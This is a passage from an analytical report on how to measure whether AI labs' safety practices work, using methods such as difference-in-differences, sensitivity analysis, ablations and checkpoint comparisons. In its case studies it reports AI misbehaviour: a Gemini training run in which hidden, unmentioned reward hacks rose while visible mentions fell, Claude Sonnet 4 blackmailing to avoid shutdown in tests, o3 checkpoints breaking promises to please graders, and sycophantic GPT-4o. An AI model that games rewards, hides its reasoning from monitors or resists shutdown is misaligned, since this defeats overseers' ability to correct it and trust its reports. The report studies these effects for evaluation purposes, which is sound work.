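With eight labs and one model from each, the standard error is 8 points. Using five models per lab reduces it to 6.2, but using a thousand per lab would reduce it only to 5.7. One model from each of 16 labs would also give 5.7. An analyst who treated the 40 models from eight labs as independent would calculate a standard error of 3.6 points and report many gaps as real when they were not.

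Extra models are more useful when the practice differs between models of the same lab, because each lab then provides its own comparison.

### What larger samples of models can show

Testing many models does help show whether labs differ at all. Bosnjakovic's study tested 18 models from six developers. Each test passage had four blanks, three of them decoys. For the blank that counted, the model chose from five options that ranged from none of a failing to a lot of it. Among the five developers with results for every behaviour, the average ranks across the 14 behaviours with a clear failing at one end were 1.64 for Anthropic, 2.29 for OpenAI, 2.79 for Mistral, 3.79 for Google and 4.50 for Meta, where 1 is best. The rankings were fairly similar from one behaviour to the next (Kendall's W = 0.527). On three scales of opinion with no right answer, such as whether a model speaks well of existing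 institutions, W was only 0.289, which is consistent with chance.

Models from the same lab differed about as much as the labs differed from one another, and Meta's models differed the most. Its small Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.23 for false balance (treating unequal evidence as equal) on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Its larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.34, better than all three Anthropic models, yet Meta still had the worst average of any lab. Bosnjakovic kept the small model because customers use such models for low-cost tasks. That is reasonable for someone choosing a supplier, but it makes Meta's ranking a poor guide to how Meta trains its best models.

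The small model also weakens the headline statistic. Bosnjakovic puts the chance of so much agreement arising by luck at about six in a million. But if one model does badly on almost every behaviour, any group that contains it will tend to rank low on almost every behaviour, even if the groups are random. A more informative test would shuffle the 18 models between the labs many times and count how often the shuffled groups' rankings agree as closely as the real labs' rankings do.

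The choice of models also affects the comparison in other ways. The Google models were mostly from its cheaper Flash range, while Anthropic's included a flagship. A lab's new major version scored better than the old one in 26 of 30 comparisons, so a lab can look better simply because the tester used its newer models.

Wang and colleagues compared 33 models from seven labs and found that some of the difference between labs remained after adjusting for capability. They measured the lab's effect on a model's rank on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the lab completely determines the rank). The effect was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Among three models with similar knowledge scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 19%.

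Two narrower studies reached different results. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals varied less within a family of models than between families, but with so few generations per family, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examined 46 models with public weights and found that the differences between families almost disappeared after adjusting for each model's size and release date, but it compared only four families.

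Labs probably differ in how safely their models behave, and some of the difference comes from which models they sell and when they released them. These studies can't explain the rest because none of them recorded what the labs did to make their models safe.

### What else differs between the labs

Before crediting frameworks with the better scores, an analyst has to consider what else the labs with good frameworks have in common. At least seven confounders are plausible, and they don't all bias the comparison in the same direction.

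| Confounder | How it could affect the comparison | Frameworks probably look |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Labs with stronger models face more pressure to publish frameworks, and capability itself changes safety scores | Better or worse, depending on the benchmark |
| Money | A rich lab can afford both policy staff and extra safety training | Better than they are |
| Talent | Good safety researchers help to write frameworks and also improve models in other ways | Better than they are |
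| Country and regulation | Chinese law requires some safety work from labs that have no framework | Worse than they are, at least on tests of refusal |
| Open weights | Labs that release their best models' weights tend to have weak frameworks or none, and open models refuse less | Better than they are |
| Product type | Labs that sell mainly to businesses may leave safety controls to the customer and feel less public pressure to publish a framework | Better than they are |
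| Leaders who care about safety | They push for a framework and for everything else that makes models safer | Better than they are |

**Capability** is the factor whose direction of effect is hardest to determine. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks but trailed other leading models on safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and first on safety. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the most capable of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tended to behave better in the blackmail scenarios, but the most capable of Alibaba's and Mistral's tended to behave worse. These trends are rough because they rest on only four to eight models per lab, but they make it risky to apply the same capability adjustment to every lab.

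Comparing two models of similar capability can sometimes work better than adjusting for capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a capability score of 149.7 and a beta version of Grok 4.3 a score of 148.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Their CAIS averages are 60.2 and 47.1, so capability is unlikely to explain that gap. xAI has a framework and DeepSeek doesn't, but the two labs also differ in country, in whether they release their best model's weights, and in many other ways. The two models score about the same on AIR-Bench.

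**Country** may explain why Z.ai ranks first on AIR-Bench without a published framework, the oddest result in the table. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese rules require security assessments before deployment and regulate what a model must refuse. If those rules raise the scores of labs without frameworks, the comparison understates the effect of frameworks elsewhere. Z.ai's score may also overstate how safe its models are. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of the company's next model, called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

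An analyst can't control for country in this comparison, because all four labs with a framework belong to American companies and the four without one are Chinese or French. The analyst would need a Chinese or European lab with a framework, or an American lab without one, rather than more models or better benchmarks.

**Open-weight models** do worse than closed ones mainly because they refuse fewer harmful requests. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, gave open models an average harm score of 1.41 and closed models 0.94. The closed models refused 58.2% of requests and the open ones 44.0%. When models did answer, open and closed ones were about equally harmful. However, in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests agents in simulated tasks, Z.ai's open GLM-5.1 was safer than several closed models and second only to Anthropic's Claude series.

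Whether to adjust for openness depends on why labs release their weights or keep them private. Openness is a mediator if a lab keeps its weights private because its framework requires it, and a confounder if the lab made the decision for commercial reasons before it had a framework.

**Product type** can make a lab look careless when the lab is serving a different market. *SciHazard* also covers systems built for scientists. One of them, InternAgent, refused only 8.3% of the requests and had the second-highest harm score of 31 models. Its developers seem to have aimed to help researchers. A lab that makes consumer chatbots has more reason to train its models to refuse and to publish a safety framework to reassure the public.

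Money, talent and leadership probably do the most to make frameworks look effective, and they are hard to separate. Leaders who care about safety spend money on it, and the money attracts researchers. Some of those researchers may have joined because the lab already had a serious framework, so talent can be partly a mediator, as it was with the workers at well-managed German firms. Outsiders can estimate a lab's revenue and count its safety papers, but they have no good measure of what its leaders would do when safety conflicts with a release date.

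Researchers usually handle confounders by adding them to a regression as control variables, but eight labs are too few for many controls. A regression with an intercept, the framework grade and one control has three numbers to estimate, which leaves 8 − 3 = 5 degrees of freedom (pieces of information) for judging how uncertain the estimates are. Controlling for all seven confounders would mean estimating nine numbers from eight labs, which is impossible.

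Even one control can make the estimate too imprecise to be useful if it is closely related to the practice. In the CAIS ranks, each step up in the framework ranking goes with 0.85 steps up in safety, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.54. The Index's Information Sharing grade can be added as a control for how open a lab is, though it is a rough measure. Its correlation with the framework grade is 0.98, which leaves hardly any independent variation in frameworks. The estimate becomes 1.75 ± 2.6, so frameworks could be twice as useful as they first appeared, or harmful.

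### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst can't control for everything, so it helps to calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result away. This is called sensitivity analysis. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, traces it to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who asked how strongly a hidden trait would need to be linked to smoking, and to lung cancer, before it could explain why smokers get the disease more often.

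A modern version produces a single number, the robustness value. It describes a confounder that explains the same share of the variation in two things: the practice, and the part of the outcome that the practice doesn't already explain. The robustness value is the smallest share that would reduce the estimated effect to zero. With no control variables, it depends only on the correlation *r*:

*f*² = *r*² ÷ (1 − *r*²)

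robustness value = ½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²)

For CAIS, *r* is 0.84, so *f*² is about 2.46 and the robustness value is 0.76. The other benchmarks have robustness values of 0.58 (HELM Safety), 0.50 (TrustLLM) and 0.29 (AIR-Bench). Without Mistral, the value for AIR-Bench falls to 0.03, so almost any confounder could account for that correlation.

A value of 0.76 means that, to remove the whole effect, a confounder would have to explain 76% of the variation in framework ranks (a correlation of about 0.87) and 76% of the remaining variation in CAIS ranks, if the two shares are equal. Few single variables in social science are that powerful. But a confounder more closely tied to the practice could remove the effect with a much weaker link to the outcome. The Information Sharing grade explains 95% of the variation in framework ranks. If the leaders' concern for safety tracks frameworks equally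 closely, it would need to explain only about 13% of the remaining variation in CAIS ranks to remove the whole effect.

Leaders who care about safety probably influence their models in some way other than through a published framework. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore compatible with frameworks working well or doing nothing, and which explanation an analyst finds more convincing will depend largely on their view of the leaders. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes the proper use of such background knowledge in sensitivity analysis as an open problem.

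An analyst with several models per lab should run the calculation on lab averages. Strezhnev shows that using individual units instead of group averages makes a result look more vulnerable to confounding than it is, because a confounder that is the same for a whole group can't explain differences within that group. In a study of American counties and attitudes to climate policy, correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

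The robustness value also measures sensitivity only to hidden confounders, not to problems with the scores themselves, such as a missing test or a misprinted average. For example, dropping Agent Red Teaming for all eight labs lowers the value for CAIS from 0.76 to 0.61.

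## Following labs before and after a change

Labs differ in traits that are hard to adjust for, such as their country and their leaders' concern for safety. Comparing a lab with itself a few months earlier avoids much of this difficulty, because such traits rarely change that quickly. For example, whatever lasting qualities put Anthropic near the top of most of Bosnjakovic's rankings would affect its models both before and after a change in practice, so they would cancel out. The steel researchers likewise compared each finishing line with itself.

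Before-and-after comparisons are harder to make for AI labs than for steel finishing lines. The steel lines kept their machinery and workers when they adopted new practices, but a new model usually comes with new data, more computing power and new training methods. Even a modest update can combine many changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff often test many minor adjustments separately and then put them into a single updated model.

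Labs also change their practices after a bad result or when they expect one, which can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose a lab's models usually fail a safety test 16% of the time, but one release fails 20% of the time by chance, and the lab responds by adding more testing. The next model would probably have returned to about 16% anyway, but observers would credit the testing. Now suppose another lab correctly expects that, without new safeguards, its next model would fail 25% of the time because it is much more capable. The lab adds a filter, and the model fails 20% of the time, the same as the previous one. The filter prevented a fifth of the failures, but a before-and-after comparison shows no effect.

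### Subtracting the common trend

Models from different labs may also improve together. Bosnjakovic found that newer models were less sycophantic than older ones at four labs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. If one of these labs had just adopted a new practice, someone who simply compared its models before and after would credit the practice with the whole improvement.

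Difference-in-differences removes the shared part by subtracting the change at labs that did not adopt the practice:

estimate = (adopter after − adopter before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose an adopter's failure rate falls from 20% to 12%, while the average at other labs falls from 20% to 15%:

(12 − 20) − (15 − 20) = −8 − (−5) = −3 points

So the practice seems to have lowered the failure rate by 3 points rather than 8. In a regression, this amounts to giving each period its own constant as well as each lab:

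failure rate of lab *i* in period *t* = *aᵢ* + *cₜ* + *b* × *Dᵢₜ* + error

This is the equation from the steel study, with labs in place of production lines and one new term, *cₜ*, which accounts for whatever affects all labs equally in that period.

A placebo test shows whether −3 is unusual. The analyst pretends that each non-adopter in turn adopted the practice and repeats the calculation, comparing that lab with the other non-adopters. The analyst leaves out Lab A, the real adopter, because the practice may have changed its results.

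| Lab | Before | After | Change | Average change at comparison labs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (adopter) | 20% | 12% | −8 | −5.0 | **−3.0** |
| B | 24% | 20% | −4 | −5.3 | +1.3 |
| C | 18% | 11% | −7 | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| D | 22% | 19% | −3 | −5.7 | +2.7 |
| E | 16% | 10% | −6 | −4.7 | −1.3 |

Lab C did not adopt the practice, yet its estimate is almost as large as Lab A's, so ordinary differences between labs could easily produce a result of −3. Even if Lab A's estimate had been −10, a single adopter among five labs would have the largest fall by luck one time in five. An analyst with one adopter would need 20 labs to reduce that chance to 5%.

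The analyst can also repeat the comparison at a placebo date, such as one generation before Lab A adopted the practice. If Lab A's failure rate was already falling 3 points faster than the other labs' at that date, the estimate of −3 probably reflects that trend rather than the practice.

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the practice, the adopter's failure rate would have changed as much as the others' did. In the example, Lab A's rate would have reached 15%. Nobody can check this directly. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more plausible, but they can't rule out that something else changed at Lab A at the same time as the practice.

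The assumption also depends on the scale used to measure change. Suppose an adopter's rate falls from 40% to 30% while the other labs' rate falls from 20% to 15%. In percentage points, the adopter's rate fell by 5 more, so the practice seems to have helped. But both rates fell by a quarter, so if safety tends to improve proportionally, the practice had no effect. The choice of scale matters less when the labs have similar starting rates.

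Synthetic control is useful when neither a single lab nor the simple average of the other labs resembles the adopter. The analyst builds a weighted average of other labs that matches the adopter's record before the change. Suppose the adopter's last three models failed 30%, 25% and 20% of the time, while Lab F's failed 34%, 28% and 24%, and Lab G's failed 26%, 22% and 16%. Weighting F and G equally matches the adopter's record exactly. If F and G then reach 18% and 10%, their average is 14%, so an adopter at 12% has improved by 2 points more than the weighted average.

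When the lab has only three earlier models and there are many other labs to choose from, some mixture of them will often match the lab's record by chance. A longer record makes the match more convincing, provided the analyst uses the same test throughout. The analyst can run today's test on old models if their weights are public or the lab still offers them, but labs retire many older models.

### OpenAI's update and rollback

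The common trend hardly matters over a few days, because few labs release new models in that time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model that ChatGPT used, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

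The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the rollback removed all the changes at once, it is good evidence that the update as a whole made the model worse, but not that the thumbs-up reward did.

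OpenAI did most of the measuring. Before the launch, its automated tests generally looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required for deployment tracked sycophancy. After the launch, the company monitored usage, user feedback and other internal signals for two days. Its account of the episode gives no sycophancy rates, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

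An outsider who had happened to ask ChatGPT the same 200 questions every day could have estimated the effect of the update by comparing its answers on 23 and 26 April, and the effect of the new system prompt by comparing its answers on 26 April and early on 28 April. Counting complaints on social media would be much less reliable, because people post more examples once a problem becomes well known.

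The episode also provides some evidence about testing before release. OpenAI ran automated tests, user trials and expert reviews, but still launched the update because the tests did not cover the behaviour that went wrong and managers gave too little weight to the experts' doubts. Recording only that OpenAI "tests before release" would leave out both problems.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release. If its later models are less sycophantic, these changes may have helped, but a before-and-after comparison would probably overstate their effect. OpenAI made the changes after an unusually bad release, and newer models at several labs were becoming less sycophantic anyway.

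### Grok's changing instructions

xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times in July 2025. Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI told Grok in its public system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

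xAI blamed something else. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. A longer extract in Willison (2025) explains that xAI ran ablations, experiments that compare a system with and without one of its parts, to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Elon Musk, who owns xAI, offered a third explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

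The timing fits xAI's explanation, since the company says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. But the public prompt had changed only a day or two earlier, and xAI had an obvious reason to blame an accident rather than a deliberate decision. Both explanations may be right, because a chatbot that matches the tone of the posts it answers will be easier to provoke if it has been told not to worry about causing offence.

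Later events could have helped to distinguish them if xAI had not also changed other things. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction, then restored an earlier prompt containing it on 15 July. If the instruction alone had caused the antisemitic replies, they should have returned. But by then xAI had released Grok 4, on 9 July, and had edited the new model's prompt to stop it from basing its opinions on Musk's, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

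The *New York Times* measured how the system prompts affected Grok's political answers. Its reporters put 41 questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok through xAI's programming interface, using the system prompts from different dates. This let them recreate old versions of the chatbot instead of having to test each one while it was in use. If they used the same underlying model throughout, the change from Grok 3 to Grok 4 can't explain the differences they found.

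By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. The *Times*, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), reports that answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. An average over all 41 questions would have partly hidden both shifts. The reporters also tested a business version without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, which is further evidence that the prompts caused the slant.

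Outsiders could test harmful requests in the same way, though political slant isn't the same as safety. They should put each request to the model many times under each prompt, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. They also need all of the instructions. If xAI's explanation is right, the lines that caused the antisemitic replies came from old code, so someone who tested only the published prompt might never reproduce those replies.

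### Google's misapplied penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut rather than doing the task properly. Google accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

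Google analysed the run and published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

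For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were not. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent and 80 not. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who monitored the model by looking for suspicious words would think it had improved greatly. Openly mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, so the model presumably also wrote less about the hacks it did mention.

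Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Language about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so a difference-in-differences estimate would attribute nearly all of the 61% fall to the penalty. But the comparison that Cheng quotes covers only this language. Hacking in the model's solutions might have risen by 26% even without the mistake, because models can learn more shortcuts as training continues.

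The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, which limits how far the figures apply to its products. Outsiders would also not know about the run if Google had not described it. The finding still matters for anyone who uses a lab's figures on hacking that its model openly discusses, because a fall in those figures may mean that the lab has taught the model to cheat less, or only to write less about cheating.

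### Why reversals and accidents help

Labs often save up improvements for a planned launch, so anything that changed since the previous model could explain a better score. When a lab reverses a change, outsiders can rule out many of these explanations. Suppose a chatbot gives sycophantic answers 10% of the time before an update, 25% while it is live and 11% after the lab withdraws it. To explain this, another cause would have to raise the rate by 15 points on one date and lower it by 14 on another, which a gradual trend can't do. If the rate had fallen only to 18%, that would suggest something else had also changed, or that the lab had not fully undone the update.

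Accidental changes reduce selection bias. Google penalised the model's reasoning by accident, not because it expected that run to go badly, so the usual worry about why a lab adopted a practice hardly applies. xAI's revived instructions would have the same advantage if they returned by mistake, as the company says. An accident may also change only one thing, although the Grok case shows that it can change more.

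These episodes are still an unrepresentative sample of what labs do. A company reverses changes that go visibly wrong, and it can keep quiet about many accidents that affect only internal models. As a result, outsiders learn more about harmful changes than about useful safeguards. A lab with a good filter against requests for biological weapons is unlikely to switch it off to show the public its effect. Labs will also rarely reverse data filtering, because they would have to train another model to undo it.

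### Changes that scores can hardly show

An exact date isn't enough if the change has little to do with how a model answers prompts. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling severe risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

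Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge in favour of more flexible responses, partly because one executive saw little sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The old pledge would have affected a model only if it had made Anthropic pause, or work harder on safeguards to avoid pausing. If it did neither, dropping it would leave every benchmark score unchanged, even if the company later became more willing to take a serious risk. A change in scores would not be much more informative, because the pledge was not the only thing that changed. Anthropic (2026) said the new version also introduced measures to increase transparency and accountability. Its list of policy versions shows three further revisions by 26 May, so a model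 in development that spring could have been subject to several versions.

In November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. A dataset of published commitments would record the dropped pledge in February as a decline in Anthropic's willingness to pause, but would not include the November delay.

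Benchmark scores won't reflect better security. They might reflect better alignment, but the delayed model will also differ from its predecessor in many other ways. One reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. The effects of that move would be hard to separate from those of the delay.

Another reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is a reasonable guess, but outsiders would need dated records of Anthropic's training runs and computing use to check it.

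The delay could also give society more time to prepare, a benefit that no test of the model can measure. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

### When other labs copy the practice

Difference-in-differences assumes that the adopter's practice doesn't affect the comparison labs. If those labs copy it, their models improve too, and the analyst mistakes this spillover for part of the common trend. In the example with Lab A, the other labs' failure rate fell by 5 points. Suppose 3 of those points came from copying Lab A's practice, and only 2 would have happened anyway. The practice then lowered Lab A's rate by 6 points, not the estimated 3. If copying had lowered the other labs' rate by 6 points as well, the estimate would be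 zero.

Anthropic deliberately tries to produce spillovers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt published safety methods and match practices that attract talented staff. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account rather than a measurement, and he has an interest in the strategy's success. But to the extent it is true, comparing Anthropic with its competitors will understate the effect of the practices that spread most.

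Staff who change jobs can also carry practices with them, but there are few public examples. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company quickly removed the instruction, and Fortune (2025) reports that an xAI executive blamed a former OpenAI employee, saying they had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The remark suggests that managers expect people to bring habits from their previous employer, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had any such practice, and the explanation was convenient for xAI.

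Influence between labs can also weaken safety practices. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge partly because of what competitors were doing, so those competitors would be a poor comparison group for studying the pledge. If criminals respond to one lab's safeguards by switching to another lab's model, misuse will fall at the first lab and rise at the second, so comparing the two labs' incident reports would exaggerate the safeguards' benefit.

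An analyst can limit these problems by recording when each comparison lab could first have learned of a practice. If a lab publishes a new training method in March, a competitor's model that finished training in February is still a fair comparison. One that began training in June may not be, even if the competitor has never mentioned the method. Comparing labs soon after a change leaves less time for copying, but practices that work slowly, such as better protection for whistleblowers, may not have had any effect yet.

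## Using experiments on the models themselves

Comparing labs with one another, or with their own past, means guessing how a model would have behaved without a given practice. In an ablation, researchers build versions of a model with and without one component, keep everything else the same, and run the same test on both. A lab's money, talent and leadership can't explain a difference in the results, because both versions share them.

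Ablations provide the strongest available evidence on practices that act on a model's weights or on the deployed system, such as data filtering, safety training and system prompts. Google's misapplied penalty was close to an accidental ablation, but most ablations are deliberate, and outsiders can run some of them.

### Changing one component

The easiest ablations change a setting and leave the weights alone. Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, can answer with or without reasoning in writing first. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, from 47.1% to 52.8% for the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest.

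Differences in training can't explain these increases, since each comparison uses a single set of weights. But the increase was 9.1 points for one of the small models and only 1.7 for the largest, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Applying either figure to a leading model would be rash, since a leading model is probably many times larger.

Experiments that change a model's training take more work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers gave copies of the model different extra training and compared how often each copy misbehaved.

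| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like those in the tests, with good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with good behaviour and the ethical reasons for it | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations that advise a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

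On these tests, training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases worked as well as training on 3 million tokens of advice. But Anthropic also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. An experiment can therefore mislead if its only test resembles the training, even if it is perfectly controlled.

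Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases similar to the test, and its blackmail rate is near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on test-like cases. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the two models differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the experiment.

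The researchers also tested the process Claude used to write and revise the advice conversations by leaving out individual steps. Without the step that improved the users' questions, the trained model misbehaved 2% of the time, too small a change to distinguish from noise. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. An outsider who recorded only that a lab "trains on ethical advice" would miss the step that accounts for nearly all of the reduction in misbehavior.

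### Training models from scratch

Data filtering takes more compute to ablate because it affects training from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8 to 9% of the documents. They repeated a small part of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same.

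The researchers had to fix the benchmark before it could measure the effect. Its questions have four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a version in which the model has to assess each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

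The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, which add safeguards after the main training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

Filtering may not work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. If so, the claim that data filtering makes models safer is too broad to test.

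A later experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), complicates that explanation. The researchers reused the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model and trained three more of the same size, changing only the training text about AI. Each test question described a dilemma and offered one good and one bad course of action. The researchers wrote training documents to match some of the questions and held out the rest.

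| Training text about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs that behave badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI changed a tendency here, not just knowledge, so the distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw may be less clear than they suggest. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. The fall from 40% to 6% is especially convincing because no documents matched those questions.

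The original model's 45% may reflect hardly any preference, since a model choosing at random between two options would pick the bad one half the time. The study's error bars reflect variation across eight ways of presenting the questions. They don't include variation between training runs, which can produce different models from the same data.

Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. If an hour costs $2, a run costs about $40,000, which a university or government institute can afford. Much of the benefit also appeared when the researchers added the good examples only in the last tenth of training, so an outsider could test similar ideas for less.

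### Comparing checkpoints from one run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing an early checkpoint with a later one shows how the training in between changed the model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method to study reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether this training teaches models to do what the grader rewards instead of what their developers intend.

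Ordinary tests can't settle this, because a model of either kind behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The team took checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and made two copies of each. It trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents in which those preferences are reversed. It then gave both copies coding tasks that gave them a reason to break an explicit promise.

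The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task and 24% if it supposedly rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The change in the gap is a difference-in-differences:

(87 − 9) − (40 − 24) = 78 − 16 = 62 points

So the later checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The gaps are more informative than the separate rates, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than it had before. The researchers think this happened because the documents mention honesty so often. The figures also come from checkpoints without safety training, rather than from the o3 that the public used.

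A model that tries to please its grader could also weaken safety training, because it might learn only what the grader wants in particular situations. Højmark et al. cite preliminary evidence from Schoen et al. (2025), who found that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

Outsiders can't repeat the o3 experiment without OpenAI's help, but they can study the OLMo 3 models, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data, code and checkpoints. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints of an OLMo 3 reasoning model. They tested for reasoning that favours behaviour such as evading shutdown or deceiving people. Before preference training and reinforcement learning, 25% of the answers contained such reasoning. The share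 rose to 46% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end.

Someone with only the step-200 checkpoint would have concluded that this training makes the model worse, the opposite of what they would have concluded from the final one. The height of the peak is very uncertain, though, because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. The lower final rate doesn't contradict the o3 result, since the two studies measured different behaviour in models with different training, but it is a reason not to treat "reinforcement learning" as a single practice with a single effect.

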